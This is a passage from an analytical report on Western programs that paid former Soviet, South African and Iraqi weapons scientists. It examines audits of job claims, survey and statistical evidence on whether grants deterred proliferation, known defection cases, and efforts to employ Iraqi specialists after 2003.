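The number came from a yearly survey by the United States Industry Coalition. Companies and institutes answered in good faith, and nobody audited their answers. The 50 projects had led to 32 commercial activities, and for nine of these the job count was based on estimates or other assumptions. An official at one large company estimated the company's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes and divided it by the average salary of Russian engineers in its Moscow office. The result is an estimate of how many engineers the money could have employed rather than a count of actual jobs.

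Two of the largest claims looked weak when the auditors visited. The department credited a project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors with 510 jobs at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and other Russian institutes. A separate Energy Department contract had supported more than 400 of them. By the time of the audit, the work was over, nobody had brought the fuel to market, and no more than 12 people were still working on anything related to it. At the Institute of Nuclear Research, the department reported 350 jobs from making radioisotopes. Institute officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part time. The two claims made up 860 jobs, almost a third of the total.

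The department said it had later confirmed the figure of 350, and complained that the auditors had turned down the institute's offer of more documents, including records of jobs at partner institutes. The auditors answered that the institute's officials had said they were not the source of the figure and could not support it. Still, the auditors could have looked at the documents with little effort, so this example is less damaging than the thorium project.

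The argument was partly about what counts as a job. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part time, and some of the people in them still worked at their old institutes. The department saw no problem with this, because its test was whether a former weapons scientist had civilian work. That test is reasonable if the aim is to make foreign offers less tempting, and the ISTC's part-time grants rested on the same idea. But GAO thought that claiming to have re-employed a weapons scientist implied that the scientist had left weapons work, which the department's test measures poorly. The department defined commercial success still more loosely, counting any project that produced revenue in the United States, even if it employed no one in Russia.

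Even at face value, the results were small for the money. The total of $309 million comes to about $111,000 for each of the 2,790 jobs. That figure overstates the cost of creating a job, since the program also paid for temporary work. The department was also far from its goal of private-sector jobs for 11,000 weapons scientists by 2019.

Everyone who supplied or used the job numbers had a reason to prefer high ones. The companies and institutes might want another project, and the department had to justify its budget to Congress. A later program could have an outsider check payroll records a year or two after the last grant payment. That count would probably be lower, but it would include only jobs that had outlasted the subsidy.

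### Paying for a new generation

Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes told the auditors that IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. On the 97 projects with good records, 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Together they received about $3.6 million.

Officials at the American laboratories disagreed about whether a scientist's age should affect participation in the program. An official at Argonne National Laboratory thought it right to question the participation of anyone born in the mid-1960s or later. One at Los Alamos wanted the program to reach scientists born in 1980 or later. Senior officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that age did not matter because older scientists pass their weapons expertise on to younger ones.

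The Livermore argument has some merit because tacit knowledge matters in weapons work, but it also counts against the program, because a subsidy that brings young people into a weapons institute may train the next group of specialists whom donors will want to redirect. GAO similarly warned that institutes could use the program for long-term recruitment and so prolong the proliferation risk.

Hiring young scientists does no harm at a fully civilian institute, but it might at one that still works on weapons. The department said that only one of the institutes the auditors had visited still did weapons work, and that projects sometimes needed young scientists to succeed and to attract older ones. The auditors replied that more than one institute had told them it still did some weapons work, and that many did research with possible weapons uses.

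The institutes were mainly worried about losing young staff to the United States and Western Europe. Those scientists were not the proliferation concern the donors had in mind, so paying to keep them at home did little for the program's purpose. A program could avoid this by listing eligible people at the start and admitting later hires only where a project cannot do without them, since anyone who joined the institute after the subsidy began has not lost any weapons work.

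### Deciding when to stop

By 2007 the conditions that had justified the program were largely gone in Russia. The economy had grown by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said they paid salaries regularly, funding had increased and there was little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern. A senior official of the Russian Atomic Energy Agency said the program was no longer relevant, and people at 5 of the 14 American companies agreed that this was true for Russia. A recent $500,000 renovation at one Ukrainian institute, which included a marble foyer and a collection of fine art, is poor evidence that the institute itself had recovered because, as the department pointed out, a former scientist there who had done well in the West had paid for it.

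The Energy Department had no exit strategy and told the auditors in September 2007 that it did not need one yet. It aimed to reach 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015. It based that target on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 specialists at risk, although it had accepted in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000.

The State Department had taken a different approach with the ISTC and the STCU. It looked at factors such as whether an institute paid its staff on time and could attract other funding, and it "graduated" those that no longer needed help. But in 2007 the Energy Department was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered graduated. The Kurchatov Institute had graduated by fiscal year 2003 and had received six new IPP projects since.

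Energy officials argued for continuing the program because recovery was uneven and the threat had changed from a mass departure of scientists to "targeted recruitment" of particular people. The State Department's tests could miss that risk, since a foreign government can approach one bomb designer at an institute that pays everyone on time. But this argument supports a much smaller program aimed at a few people. Thirteen years after the program began, the department had only recently started its first systematic study of which institutes posed the greatest risk.

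Meanwhile, the department started IPP projects in Iraq and Libya, and others to support an American plan to expand civilian nuclear power. A senior official said the department had widened the program to keep it relevant. Every year since 1998, the program had carried over more unspent money than Congress gave it for the following year, and in September 2007 it had about $30 million left. Yet scientists at nine institutes reported waiting three months to a year for their pay, which defeats the purpose of a grant meant to support them until they find better jobs.

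The department accepted 8 of the audit's 11 recommendations and agreed that it should think harder about an exit strategy for Russia. It refused to reassess the whole program, saying internal reviews had already justified it. The auditors answered that those reviews, in 2004 and 2006, had covered all of the department's work with weapons scientists, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which no longer existed.

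A fixed end date would have avoided much of this dispute, but it could also have done harm. Institute officials said IPP had helped most during the hard years of the late 1990s, and a five-year limit set in 1994 would have ended the program in 1999. Graduation adjusts to events better, but it gives an institute a reason to look poor, and it works only if every donor respects the decision. A program might combine the two by setting an end date and letting donors extend it for named institutes that still meet published tests of need and risk.

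### When Russia no longer wanted the help

Russia ultimately made the decision for the ISTC's donors when its president signed a decree in 2010 to withdraw from the center. By the end of 2015, the ISTC had closed its Moscow office and moved its headquarters to Astana, Kazakhstan.

The decision fitted what Russian officials had been saying for some time. In September 2006 the deputy head of the Atomic Energy Agency said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security projects. That may well have been true, since the institutes' finances had improved. But the programs also brought foreigners who asked questions, and officials who handled payments for IPP told GAO that the Russian and Ukrainian governments were increasingly resisting the requirement that scientists declare their weapons experience.

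A host could end the program because it no longer needs the money or because it no longer wants visitors, and donors might not be able to tell which. Withdrawal also ends the monitors' visits, which could have helped donors find out. Donors who want to keep some access after the payments stop have to secure it in a separate agreement at the start, while the host still has a reason to accept.

### The two centers in 2025 and 2026

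The ISTC kept operating after its original work in Russia ended. In *Kazakhstan*, its executive director, Angelieva (2025), reported that since its founding the center had supported more than 4,700 projects and 85,000 scientists, with about $1.5 billion in funding and operations in around 100 countries. These cumulative totals show little about how much it does now.

On 18 December 2025 the ISTC's governing board, still chaired by Ronald Lehman, met online and approved three Japanese-funded projects. One will study how wild cereals in Kazakhstan adapt to radioactive contamination. The other two, in Tajikistan and Armenia, concern producing hydrogen from sunlight and from farm and food waste. The ISTC presented all three as support for research and innovation and did not mention former weapons scientists. The board also approved a 2026 budget, but the center's announcement did not give the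 amount. Other recent work listed by the ISTC includes helping Southeast Asian countries prepare for medical emergencies involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and taking part in G7 meetings in Paris on reducing such risks. The center now looks more like a general body for scientific cooperation and security training than a program for keeping bomb designers in their home countries.

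The STCU still had a part in funding research in Ukraine in 2026, more than four years into Russia's full-scale invasion. A notice on the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs referred applicants to the STCU for Magnetism for Ukraine 2026, a program that funds 12-month projects in magnetism and related fields. Researchers must work at a Ukrainian institution and live in the country for at least half of the project. The notice does not show how large the STCU's budget was or how many former weapons scientists it still reached.

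The United States also supported Ukrainian specialists through other channels. CRDF Global's *Support for Scientists, Technicians, and Engineers Publishing Articles* (2025), offered on behalf of the State Department's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped specialists in aeronautics, materials science, nuclear science, quantum technology and artificial intelligence publish in international journals. It supported their careers rather than paying them a salary, and it covered fields well beyond those that had worried donors in 1992.

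## What the evidence says about prevention

The ISTC, the STCU and IPP could count grants, working days and jobs. But their donors mainly wanted to keep specialists from selling weapons knowledge, and nobody can count sales that did not happen. If few scientists sold anything, the grants may have persuaded them not to, or most of them may never have meant to sell.

### Why prevention is hard to measure

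An evaluator who finds no sales of specialist knowledge has some reason to think a grant program works, but would quite often find none if the program had never existed. Suppose that three out of several thousand specialists would sell their knowledge without help, and that the program reduces this to one, preventing two-thirds of the sales. If intelligence services have a one-in-three chance of discovering each secret sale, they have about a 30 percent chance of discovering none without the program and a 67 percent chance with it.

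Emigration is easier to observe than the sale of weapons knowledge, but counting emigrants is a poor substitute because it misses other ways that knowledge spreads. A National Academies report notes that hostile governments can also get information from scientists on short trips or over the internet, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. Parrish and Robinson (2000) also describe "brain drain through training", in which foreigners come to institutes in the former Soviet states to study weapons and missile technology.

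Scientists who received grants also differed from other scientists before anyone paid them, because institutes chose their teams, governments gave or withheld consent, and reviewers picked projects for their scientific strength or because they were worried about an institute. An evaluator therefore can't credit later differences between the two groups to the money alone. In March 2001, American reviewers funded only about a third of the proposals they judged suitable. Drawing lots for even some of those grants would have allowed a fair comparison of winners and losers at almost no cost.

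### How many scientists said they would go

Nobody could observe secret sales, so researchers asked scientists what they would be willing to do. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) used the survey to test whether Western aid reduced the proliferation risk.

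Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21 percent of the scientists said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the rest.

A yes was only weak evidence that a scientist would sell a weapon, because the question was about moving to a country to work in his or her own field, which might not involve weapons. People also say they would consider things they never do. On the other hand, some scientists who would have gone may not have told the interviewer, so the true share who would go could be higher or lower than a fifth.

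The sample also left out the people the CIA had worried about most in 1992. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere who worked in weapons-related fields. The survey therefore provides little direct evidence about nuclear weapons designers.

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, surveyed employees in five of Russia's nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70), and at missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. He reported in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001) that more than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. One respondent thought it hardly mattered where the money came from, because "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

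| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Living or economic conditions had declined since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work outside Russia (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |
| Would work in another country's military complex | not given | 21% |

By these measures, the nuclear specialists had suffered more, yet fewer of them wanted to go abroad. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical, but it suggests that hardship alone does not explain who wanted to leave. Residents of the closed nuclear cities may have doubted they would get permission to leave, or felt more loyal to the state, which had once given them better food, pay and housing than their neighbors had.

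The missile workers' 21 percent matches the figure from Ball's lecture, but the two measure different things. Tikhonov's respondents said they would do military work for another country, without reference to North Korea or Iran. Ball and Gerber's respondents said they would consider moving to one of four named countries, but not necessarily to work on weapons. The nuclear workers' 14 percent covers anyone who would like a job abroad, and many of them may have had Germany or the United States in mind. The surveys strongly suggest that more than a few people were open to an offer, but they don't show how many would have helped a covert program.

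### Whether grants changed the answers

Half of Ball and Gerber's respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied and failed, and 38 percent had never applied. Among the grant holders, 12 percent were willing to work in one of the four countries. Among everyone else, 25 percent were. Ball concluded that "the programs work." (The two halves average 18.5 percent, a little below the reported 21 percent, so the overall figure probably uses a slightly different set of answers or some weighting.)

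The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the respondents were a simple random sample, the 13-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, since the scientists came from only 20 institutes and colleagues may think alike, but it would have to more than double for the range to include zero.

Selection is a more serious problem, because scientists who won Western grants may already have had friends in the West, spoken English or hoped for a career there. Such people would have had little interest in moving to Pyongyang even if their applications had failed. Age could matter too, because the ISTC looked for experienced weapons scientists, who by 2002 were no longer young, and older scientists were less willing to go whether or not they had grants. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a paper about the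 same 602 people, found that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic norms than socially oriented ones.

Selection could explain the whole gap, but only through a trait that has a very large influence on willingness and is much more common among grant holders. Suppose grants have no effect, but 8 percent of scientists with close Western contacts would consider one of the four countries, compared with 28 percent of those without. If 80 percent of grant holders and only 15 percent of the others had close contacts, the rates for the two groups would be exactly 12 and 25 percent. Western contacts might come close to being such a trait, because donors often wanted a foreign collaborator on a project. Age or sex alone probably would not.

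Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that surveyed scientists with Russian grants were no less willing to leave than those without them. This counts against the explanation that grant winners are simply better scientists with good prospects at home, since that should have made winners of Russian grants less willing to leave too. It doesn't rule out selection by Western contacts, which a scientist didn't need to win a Russian grant. Russian grants may also have been too small to change anyone's mind.

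Comparing grant holders with failed applicants would have been a better test, because both groups had wanted Western money. In her lecture, Ball combined the sample's 72 or so failed applicants with the roughly 229 people who had never applied. Even if she had separated them, the failed applicants were too few for a precise estimate. If 25 percent of them were willing to go, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

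Selection could also have hidden part of a real effect. American reviewers sometimes funded a weaker project because they were worried about its institute. If they were good at spotting people who might sell their knowledge, grant holders would have started out more willing than average to do so, and the grants would have had a larger effect than the 13-point gap suggests.

Some scientists may also not have answered honestly. The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants. Scientists living partly on Western money had an obvious reason not to tell a Western-funded interviewer that they would consider working in Iran, while scientists without grants had less to lose. Anonymity would reduce this problem only if the scientists believed their answers were anonymous.

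The gap therefore probably includes some real effect, though its size is very uncertain. If all 13 points were real and applied to the 21,000 senior scientists whom the two centers had paid by March 2001, about 2,700 fewer people would have been open to an offer. The donors had spent $328.5 million on projects, or about $120,000 for each of those people. If one in a hundred of them would eventually have accepted an offer, which is just an assumption, the program would have prevented about 27 departures at around $12 million each. A government that fears a covert bomb might think that cheap. But if only a quarter of the gap was real, the cost would rise to about $48 million per departure.

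### What a year's pay did for Soviet scientists

A study of a different program avoids much of the selection problem. The International Science Foundation, funded by the financier George Soros, gave emergency grants of $500 while the ISTC had yet to open. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) used the foundation's simple eligibility rule to estimate how the grants affected more than 28,000 scientists. The detailed estimates come from her earlier draft, Ganguli (2011), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

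The foundation wanted to pay quickly, so it did not judge the quality of each applicant's research. Anyone who had published at least three articles in qualifying journals since 1988 could get the money by applying and certifying a few facts, including that they intended to spend most of 1993 on research. The $500 was worth about a year's salary.

Ganguli gives the example of two physicists of about the same age who live in Moscow and each published two articles in 1992. One had also published an article in 1988 and was eligible for the grant. The other's earlier article came out in 1987, which was too early to qualify. A year's difference in the date of one old article probably wouldn't by itself affect what a scientist did after 1993. If the scientists just inside the limit did better than those just outside it, the grant is the most likely reason.

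The method, a regression discontinuity, has to allow for the many eligible scientists who did not apply. Some scientists just outside the limit also appear as recipients, partly because names were hard to match. Crossing the limit raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 15 percentage points and the average number of articles from 1994 to 1997 by about 0.4. If the grants caused the whole increase in articles, each additional recipient published about 2.6 more (0.4 divided by 0.15). A fuller statistical model gave a smaller estimate of 1.9 extra articles, compared with an average total of 1.7 for scientists just outside the limit.

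The grant roughly doubled a scientist's output and seems to have kept people in science. Half of the scientists just outside the limit published something from 1998 to 2002, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points.

To check whether the method might produce such results by accident, Ganguli compared scientists just above and below four publications, all of whom were eligible, and found no jump. She also followed the scientists closest to the limit from year to year and found that the eligible ones published about 20 percent more than the others after 1993. That estimate is smaller than the doubling partly because it includes eligible people who never took the money. The doubling is less certain, because dividing by 15 percent also makes any error in the original jump nearly seven times as large.

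The grants' effect depended on what other options scientists had. Outside Moscow, where other jobs and grants were scarce, the money kept many scientists in research. In Moscow, it had no measurable effect on whether they stayed. A $500 grant can change a career when it equals a year's pay and the local economy has collapsed, but it may do much less where a scientist can easily find another job.

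Ganguli measured whether scientists stayed in science, not whether the grants prevented proliferation. Her scientists did mainly basic research, and the foundation did not select them for weapons skills. She counted scientists as staying in science if they published at least one article in the period. A physicist who joined a secret weapons program would probably stop publishing, and her data could not distinguish that physicist from one who left science for an ordinary job. She would also have counted a scientist who sold secrets but kept publishing as a success.

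Keeping people in science doesn't always reduce the danger, either. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Bomb designers who become traders gradually lose tacit knowledge that a grant might have helped them retain. The donors thought that a poor, idle specialist was still more likely to sell secrets than a busy one, but Ganguli's results can't show whether they were right.

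Grants could even help people leave, since a scientist might spend $500 on food or on a plane ticket. Ganguli found that the $500 grant had no significant effect on emigration overall, though it cut the emigration rate by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. But a further $1,000, which the best scientists divided among their research teams, seems to have made the team leaders more likely to emigrate, perhaps because continued research kept them attractive to foreign employers. Donors who want to keep scientists at home can't assume that every research grant will help.

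### The known attempts and offers

In 1992 a large group of missile specialists from Miass boarded a plane in Moscow for Pyongyang, but a last-minute intervention stopped them from leaving. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, in their introduction to Tikhonov, call this the only known attempt by a large group of missile experts to cross the border. Members of the group had reportedly visited North Korea beforehand to see what life and work there would be like. If so, they had planned the move carefully and were not acting only out of desperation.

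The specialists bound for North Korea could not get an ISTC grant because the center had not yet opened. A grant might have made a difference, since they were willing to make a drastic move to find work. But they might still have taken a much better-paid job abroad if the ISTC had offered them only a few months' work a year at home. The people who took them off the plane prevented the transfer without any donor's money. Because the specialists were colleagues, together they could have brought North Korea far more practical experience than the same number of strangers.

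Igor Domaradskij's story also comes from the period before the ISTC had money to give. He had been a director at Obolensk, one of the main Soviet institutes for biological weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, and reportedly got no response. A grant might well have mattered to him, because he was looking for almost any work. But the account is his own, and he seems not to have found a buyer.

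The ISTC and the STCU were both already open when Vyacheslav Danilenko was working in Iran. Danilenko had spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, where he studied how explosions can turn carbon into tiny diamonds. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, apparently to help make such diamonds, and had also lectured on the physics of explosions. The agency did not name the expert, but journalists and outside analysts identified him as Danilenko. The agency had "strong indications" that the expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, which a country could use in a nuclear weapon. Danilenko denied helping with nuclear weapons and said he had worked on diamonds. Even if that was his only purpose, he could have taught his hosts something useful for a bomb, because both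 kinds of work require precise control and measurement of explosions.

It is unclear whether Danilenko could have obtained a grant. The centers paid teams at institutes, with their governments' consent, and by most accounts he had left the weapons laboratory and was trying to make a living from industrial diamonds in Ukraine. Helping him find a Western customer would have been close to IPP's purpose and might have made the Iranian contract less attractive. But his work in Iran also had a civilian product, so moving him into civilian work would not have been enough unless someone checked who was buying it.

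The best evidence that Western money affected a decision comes from biological institutes. In GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), State and Defense Department officials said that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to get expertise and materials from at least 15 former Soviet biological weapons institutes. Russian officials at three of the six institutes GAO visited in December 1999 said foreign representatives had proposed questionable research with possible military uses. They said their institutes had refused because of a pledge made to the United States in return for aid.

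The institutes had much to lose by breaking the pledge. Obolensk's budget had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to about $2.5 million in 1999, and many senior scientists at the institutes earned $40 to $80 a month. American-funded ISTC projects were expected to give senior biological weapons scientists an average of 174 days of work. At $20 a day, the lower rate the centers paid in 2001, they would earn about $3,500, almost five years' pay for someone earning $60 a month. An Iranian offer would have had to make up for losing this income as well as the institute's future grants.

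The refusals are still weaker evidence than they seem. All six institutes received American aid, and their officials were talking to American auditors, so they had reason to say that the pledge had worked. The institutes might also have refused anyway. GAO does not report how the 15 or more nonmilitary institutes that had never received ISTC money responded to similar offers, which would be a useful comparison. State and Defense officials said they had evidence that the programs had discouraged cooperation with Iran and others at 15 or more institutes, but the evidence was classified. Even if a director refuses, a scientist at the institute could still accept a private offer.

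Accounts conflict on whether biological weapons scientists moved to countries that worried the United States. The officials GAO met at the six institutes knew of nobody who had, and said most scientists who left had gone to the United States or Europe. But the former deputy chief of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian enterprise that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons program, told GAO of such cases, and press reports also described some. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser quoted by Issues in Science and Technology, estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

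The programs gave donors more information, which is easier to show than prevention. By 2000, the United States had gained some access to more than 30 of the roughly 50 former biological weapons institutes. The Defense Department told Congress it had high confidence that institutes such as Obolensk were no longer doing offensive work. Institute officials were also willing to tell American visitors about approaches from abroad that they might otherwise have concealed. But the military institutes, where secret weapons work was most likely to continue, stayed closed to the donors.

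### Why so few seem to have gone

If the small number of known departures is close to the true number, several things besides grants could explain it. One is that most weapons scientists did not want to help such countries. Ball and Gerber found that Russian scientists generally felt responsible for how others used their research and put their country's interests above their own. A majority approved of restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. These attitudes probably kept many people from considering an offer, though about a fifth of the respondents were still willing to consider one.

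Family ties probably kept others at home, since a move to North Korea would have meant taking a family into a very closed country or leaving it behind. The evidence for this is thin. Older scientists were less willing to move, but that might reflect their families, their pensions or their age.

Many of the people most able to leave also had better choices than North Korea or Iran. *International scientific migrations* describes the typical emigrant of 1992 and 1993 as a man between 31 and 45 with a doctorate, a theoretical specialty and usually many publications. Someone like this could hope for a university post in the West. Most emigrants came from Moscow, St. Petersburg and Novosibirsk. Scientists left the closed cities too, but Pikayev told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that they had gone to the West (*Leftover nuclear nightmares*, 2001). Western universities and companies may unintentionally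 have done more than the ISTC to draw scientists away from worse employers. They had less to offer engineers who had published little and whose main experience was secret.

The evidence is clearest for Russian security controls, because in some cases officials are known to have stopped a transfer. They stopped the Miass group after it had boarded its plane. Parrish and Robinson report that in July 1998 the Russian government, citing national security, closed a training program for Iranian students at Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg. A grant to an individual scientist would probably not have ended that program, because the university provided the training and nobody had to leave Russia. But Pikayev and Wolfsthal warned that specialists could also send what they knew by computer, fax or phone, and that such transfers would be hard to detect.

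Buyers may also have gained less from each recruit than donors feared. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that expertise depends on teams and on how an organization manages and shares their knowledge. A scientist who moves abroad alone leaves most of that behind. Her argument fits the slow progress of early nuclear programs, even when they had outside help. It could also explain why states made fewer offers than the CIA expected in 1992, or why some offers led to little. But a program that already has a capable team may need only one expert to solve a difficult problem, as the International Atomic Energy Agency suspected had happened in Iran.

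These explanations can all be true, and each suggests a different group that grants could influence. Grants had less to prevent at Sarov, where controls were already tight. A biologist at an open institute could travel more easily, might earn $60 a month and, by the late 1990s, might be contacted by Iran. A grant was more likely to change that person's decision, especially if it came with a pledge and breaking the pledge would end the whole institute's funding.

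## Programs in states that gave up their weapons

A treaty that bans a technology puts specialists out of work deliberately, and on a date its drafters can know in advance. Donors had no such warning of the Soviet collapse. South Africa, Iraq and Libya are closer to the treaty case because each lost its weapons program by decision, agreement or force. In all three, someone then had to decide who would pay those who knew how to build the weapons.

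### South Africa's severance dispute

South Africa ran a secret nuclear weapons program from 1974 to 1990. It built six bombs, started a seventh and then dismantled its arsenal voluntarily, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994) reports that the country's Atomic Energy Corporation had a budget of about 1 billion rand in 1990, 70 percent of it from government subsidies, and had since lost 480 million rand. Its staff had fallen from 8,200 to 2,900 as the government pushed it to support itself commercially. Some workers found other jobs inside the nuclear complex. GroundUp's *Apartheid’s Nuclear Shame* describes one who moved from Advena, a weapons site, to the nuclear research center at Pelindaba.

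Sixteen missile and nuclear scientists lost their jobs at one of the corporation's weapons facilities, apparently in April 1993. South African newspapers, as summarized by the American agency, reported that the scientists threatened to reveal secrets unless they got severance pay. They said they would expose the foreign suppliers of the bomb program's specialized equipment, and repeatedly claimed they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries.

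People looking for a secret buyer would be unlikely to make public threats, so the scientists were probably bargaining with their former employer. Carrying out their threat to expose the suppliers would have embarrassed South Africa but helped other governments shut those suppliers down, whereas their other threat, to build a bomb for a paying customer, was what the ISTC's donors feared. The sixteen made up about 0.3 percent of the roughly 5,300 people who had left the corporation. Their severance would have cost little compared with the budget cuts, but a government that pays only after a threat encourages more threats. Settling the terms before the layoffs would have avoided this problem.

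South African skills did later reach a covert program through private engineering firms. In 2004 South African police seized eleven shipping containers of equipment built for Libya's planned uranium enrichment plant. The order had come through the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment program. Some of the businessmen involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own enrichment program. They would not have received severance pay meant for weapons staff, because they were contractors.

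### Iraq before and after the invasion

Iraq stopped making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but Saddam Hussein tried to keep the people who knew how to make them. The *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report* (2005) of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, describes a law that gave key scientists cash twice a year, disguised as academic grants. One document named 136 intended recipients, and the team could link 48 of them to the old weapons programs. Saddam made these payments to keep weapons skills available, but an inspector who saw only the payments could not have told them from ISTC grants.

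The invasion in March 2003 removed the government that had paid Iraq's weapons scientists. Before the war, a working group in a State Department study had urged the conversion of Iraq's arms industry, but this never happened. The Arms Control Association's *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise* quotes the group's argument that scientists who could make mustard gas "can very well produce medicine." In June, Wolfsthal (2003) called for putting chemical weapons experts to work in the petrochemical industry and biologists in pharmaceuticals. That month John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress that officials were planning a program, but that it would begin only after the "exploitation phase," apparently meaning the search for weapons and the questioning of those who had made them.

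The State Department announced the program on 18 December, nine months after the invasion. Jonathan Tucker, a former UN weapons inspector, said the program "may be too little, too late" in The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*. He said important scientists had already gone to Syria, Sudan and elsewhere, and in November the press had reported that the head of Iraq's long-range missile program had fled to Iran.

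### Finding and paying the Iraqi scientists

The Washington Times (2003) reported that the first phase had $2 million for six months and that up to $20 million could follow. The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program* (2003) listed five projects that could start quickly: six workshops on rebuilding Iraq, with 100 participants each; six training seminars for 25 to 50 people; interviews by fellow scientists; visits to look for specialists in Basra and Mosul; and a demonstration of desalination technology. Only the desalination project promised many people continuing work. The others mostly helped officials find specialists and prepare them for later projects.

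They had to search because nobody had a reliable list, even after years of UN inspections. The inspectors had about 3,500 names from Iraq's own declarations, but an Iraqi official told the Iraq Survey Group after the war that Iraq had padded the list to confuse the inspectors. A host government that intends to cheat can therefore make a list unreliable by adding names as well as by omitting them. American intelligence agencies had counted about 1,000 people in 2002, and a senior Iraqi from the old programs thought that between 600 and 1,100 scientists had the core skills.

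The State Department sent Alexander Dehgan, a tropical biologist and lawyer, to Baghdad in January 2004 to find these people. He described his six months there in an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004). The Iraq Survey Group at first refused to share what it knew, so Dehgan started from an incomplete Iraqi list and a colleague's survey of 40 to 50 years of Iraqi scientific publications. He then talked for hours with each scientist who came to the center and asked for more names. He thought that about 500 of the 40,000 people in Iraq's state military industries mattered. He recruited technicians as well as scientists, because a technician knows how to make the product, while a senior scientist may run a laboratory without touching the equipment.

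Paying them was also difficult. The department had no way to transfer money into Iraq, so Dehgan carried cash from Kuwait until a Kuwaiti bank bought control of an Iraqi one and could move the funds. The occupation authority could not pay senior members of Saddam's Baath party, who included some of the most important scientists. Dehgan could pay them from a special State Department fund, but he still sought agreement from Washington, an Iraqi minister and the committee that enforced the ban.

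Dehgan wanted to make the center an intergovernmental organization like the ISTC, partly so that it would look less American and be less of a target. By his account, the department's lawyers resisted for six months, then recommended the idea themselves after the occupation authority that would have signed the agreement had dissolved. The lawyers might dispute this, and they had some reason to be cautious about an international body founded by an occupying power. But a standard agreement drafted before the war would have avoided the argument.

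The first 50 recruits worked in mixed teams as consultants to Iraqi ministries. Dehgan also planned grants to rebuild laboratories, money for new companies and travel to scientific conferences. The center paid the scientists more than their salaries under Saddam, but his government had also given out houses and cars, and insurgents offered far more.

By January 2005, about 120 scientists were in the program, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). That was roughly a quarter of Dehgan's figure of 500. But the previous October, a State Department official had said the programs had "identified and engaged" the "overwhelming majority" of 400 to 500 relevant people, Kerr reports in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*. Both statements could be accurate, because officials may have counted a scientist as engaged after an interview or a seminar.

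The US Energy Department ran a separate effort through IPP at the State Department's request. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat, GAO found. Officials kept the projects short because of the violence, and most had no commercial prospects. The occupation authority had proposed a budget of $102 million to $113.4 million for 2003 to 2006. But Hunter and Salama, in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, found it difficult to trace how much money went to retaining and employing scientists.

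### Danger, arrest and offers from Iran

Taking the job could get a scientist killed. Dehgan said insurgents treated cooperation with the Americans as punishable by death. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, said that one scientist had died immediately after talking to his team and that another had survived being shot six times. Both had spoken to weapons investigators and may have had no connection to the jobs program, but that distinction would have done little to reassure an Iraqi deciding whether to visit an American-funded center.

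Attackers also killed people with no link to weapons, including teachers of Arabic and history, and kidnappers often wanted only a ransom. In September 2005 Iraq's higher education ministry said that 146 university professors had died in two years, while an engineering professor in Baghdad counted at least 58 since April 2003. Neither count measures how much extra risk the program's participants faced. David Albright, another former inspector, argued that Washington should move the scientists out of Iraq. That might have saved lives, but the program would have had to give up one of its two stated goals, which was to have the scientists help rebuild the country.

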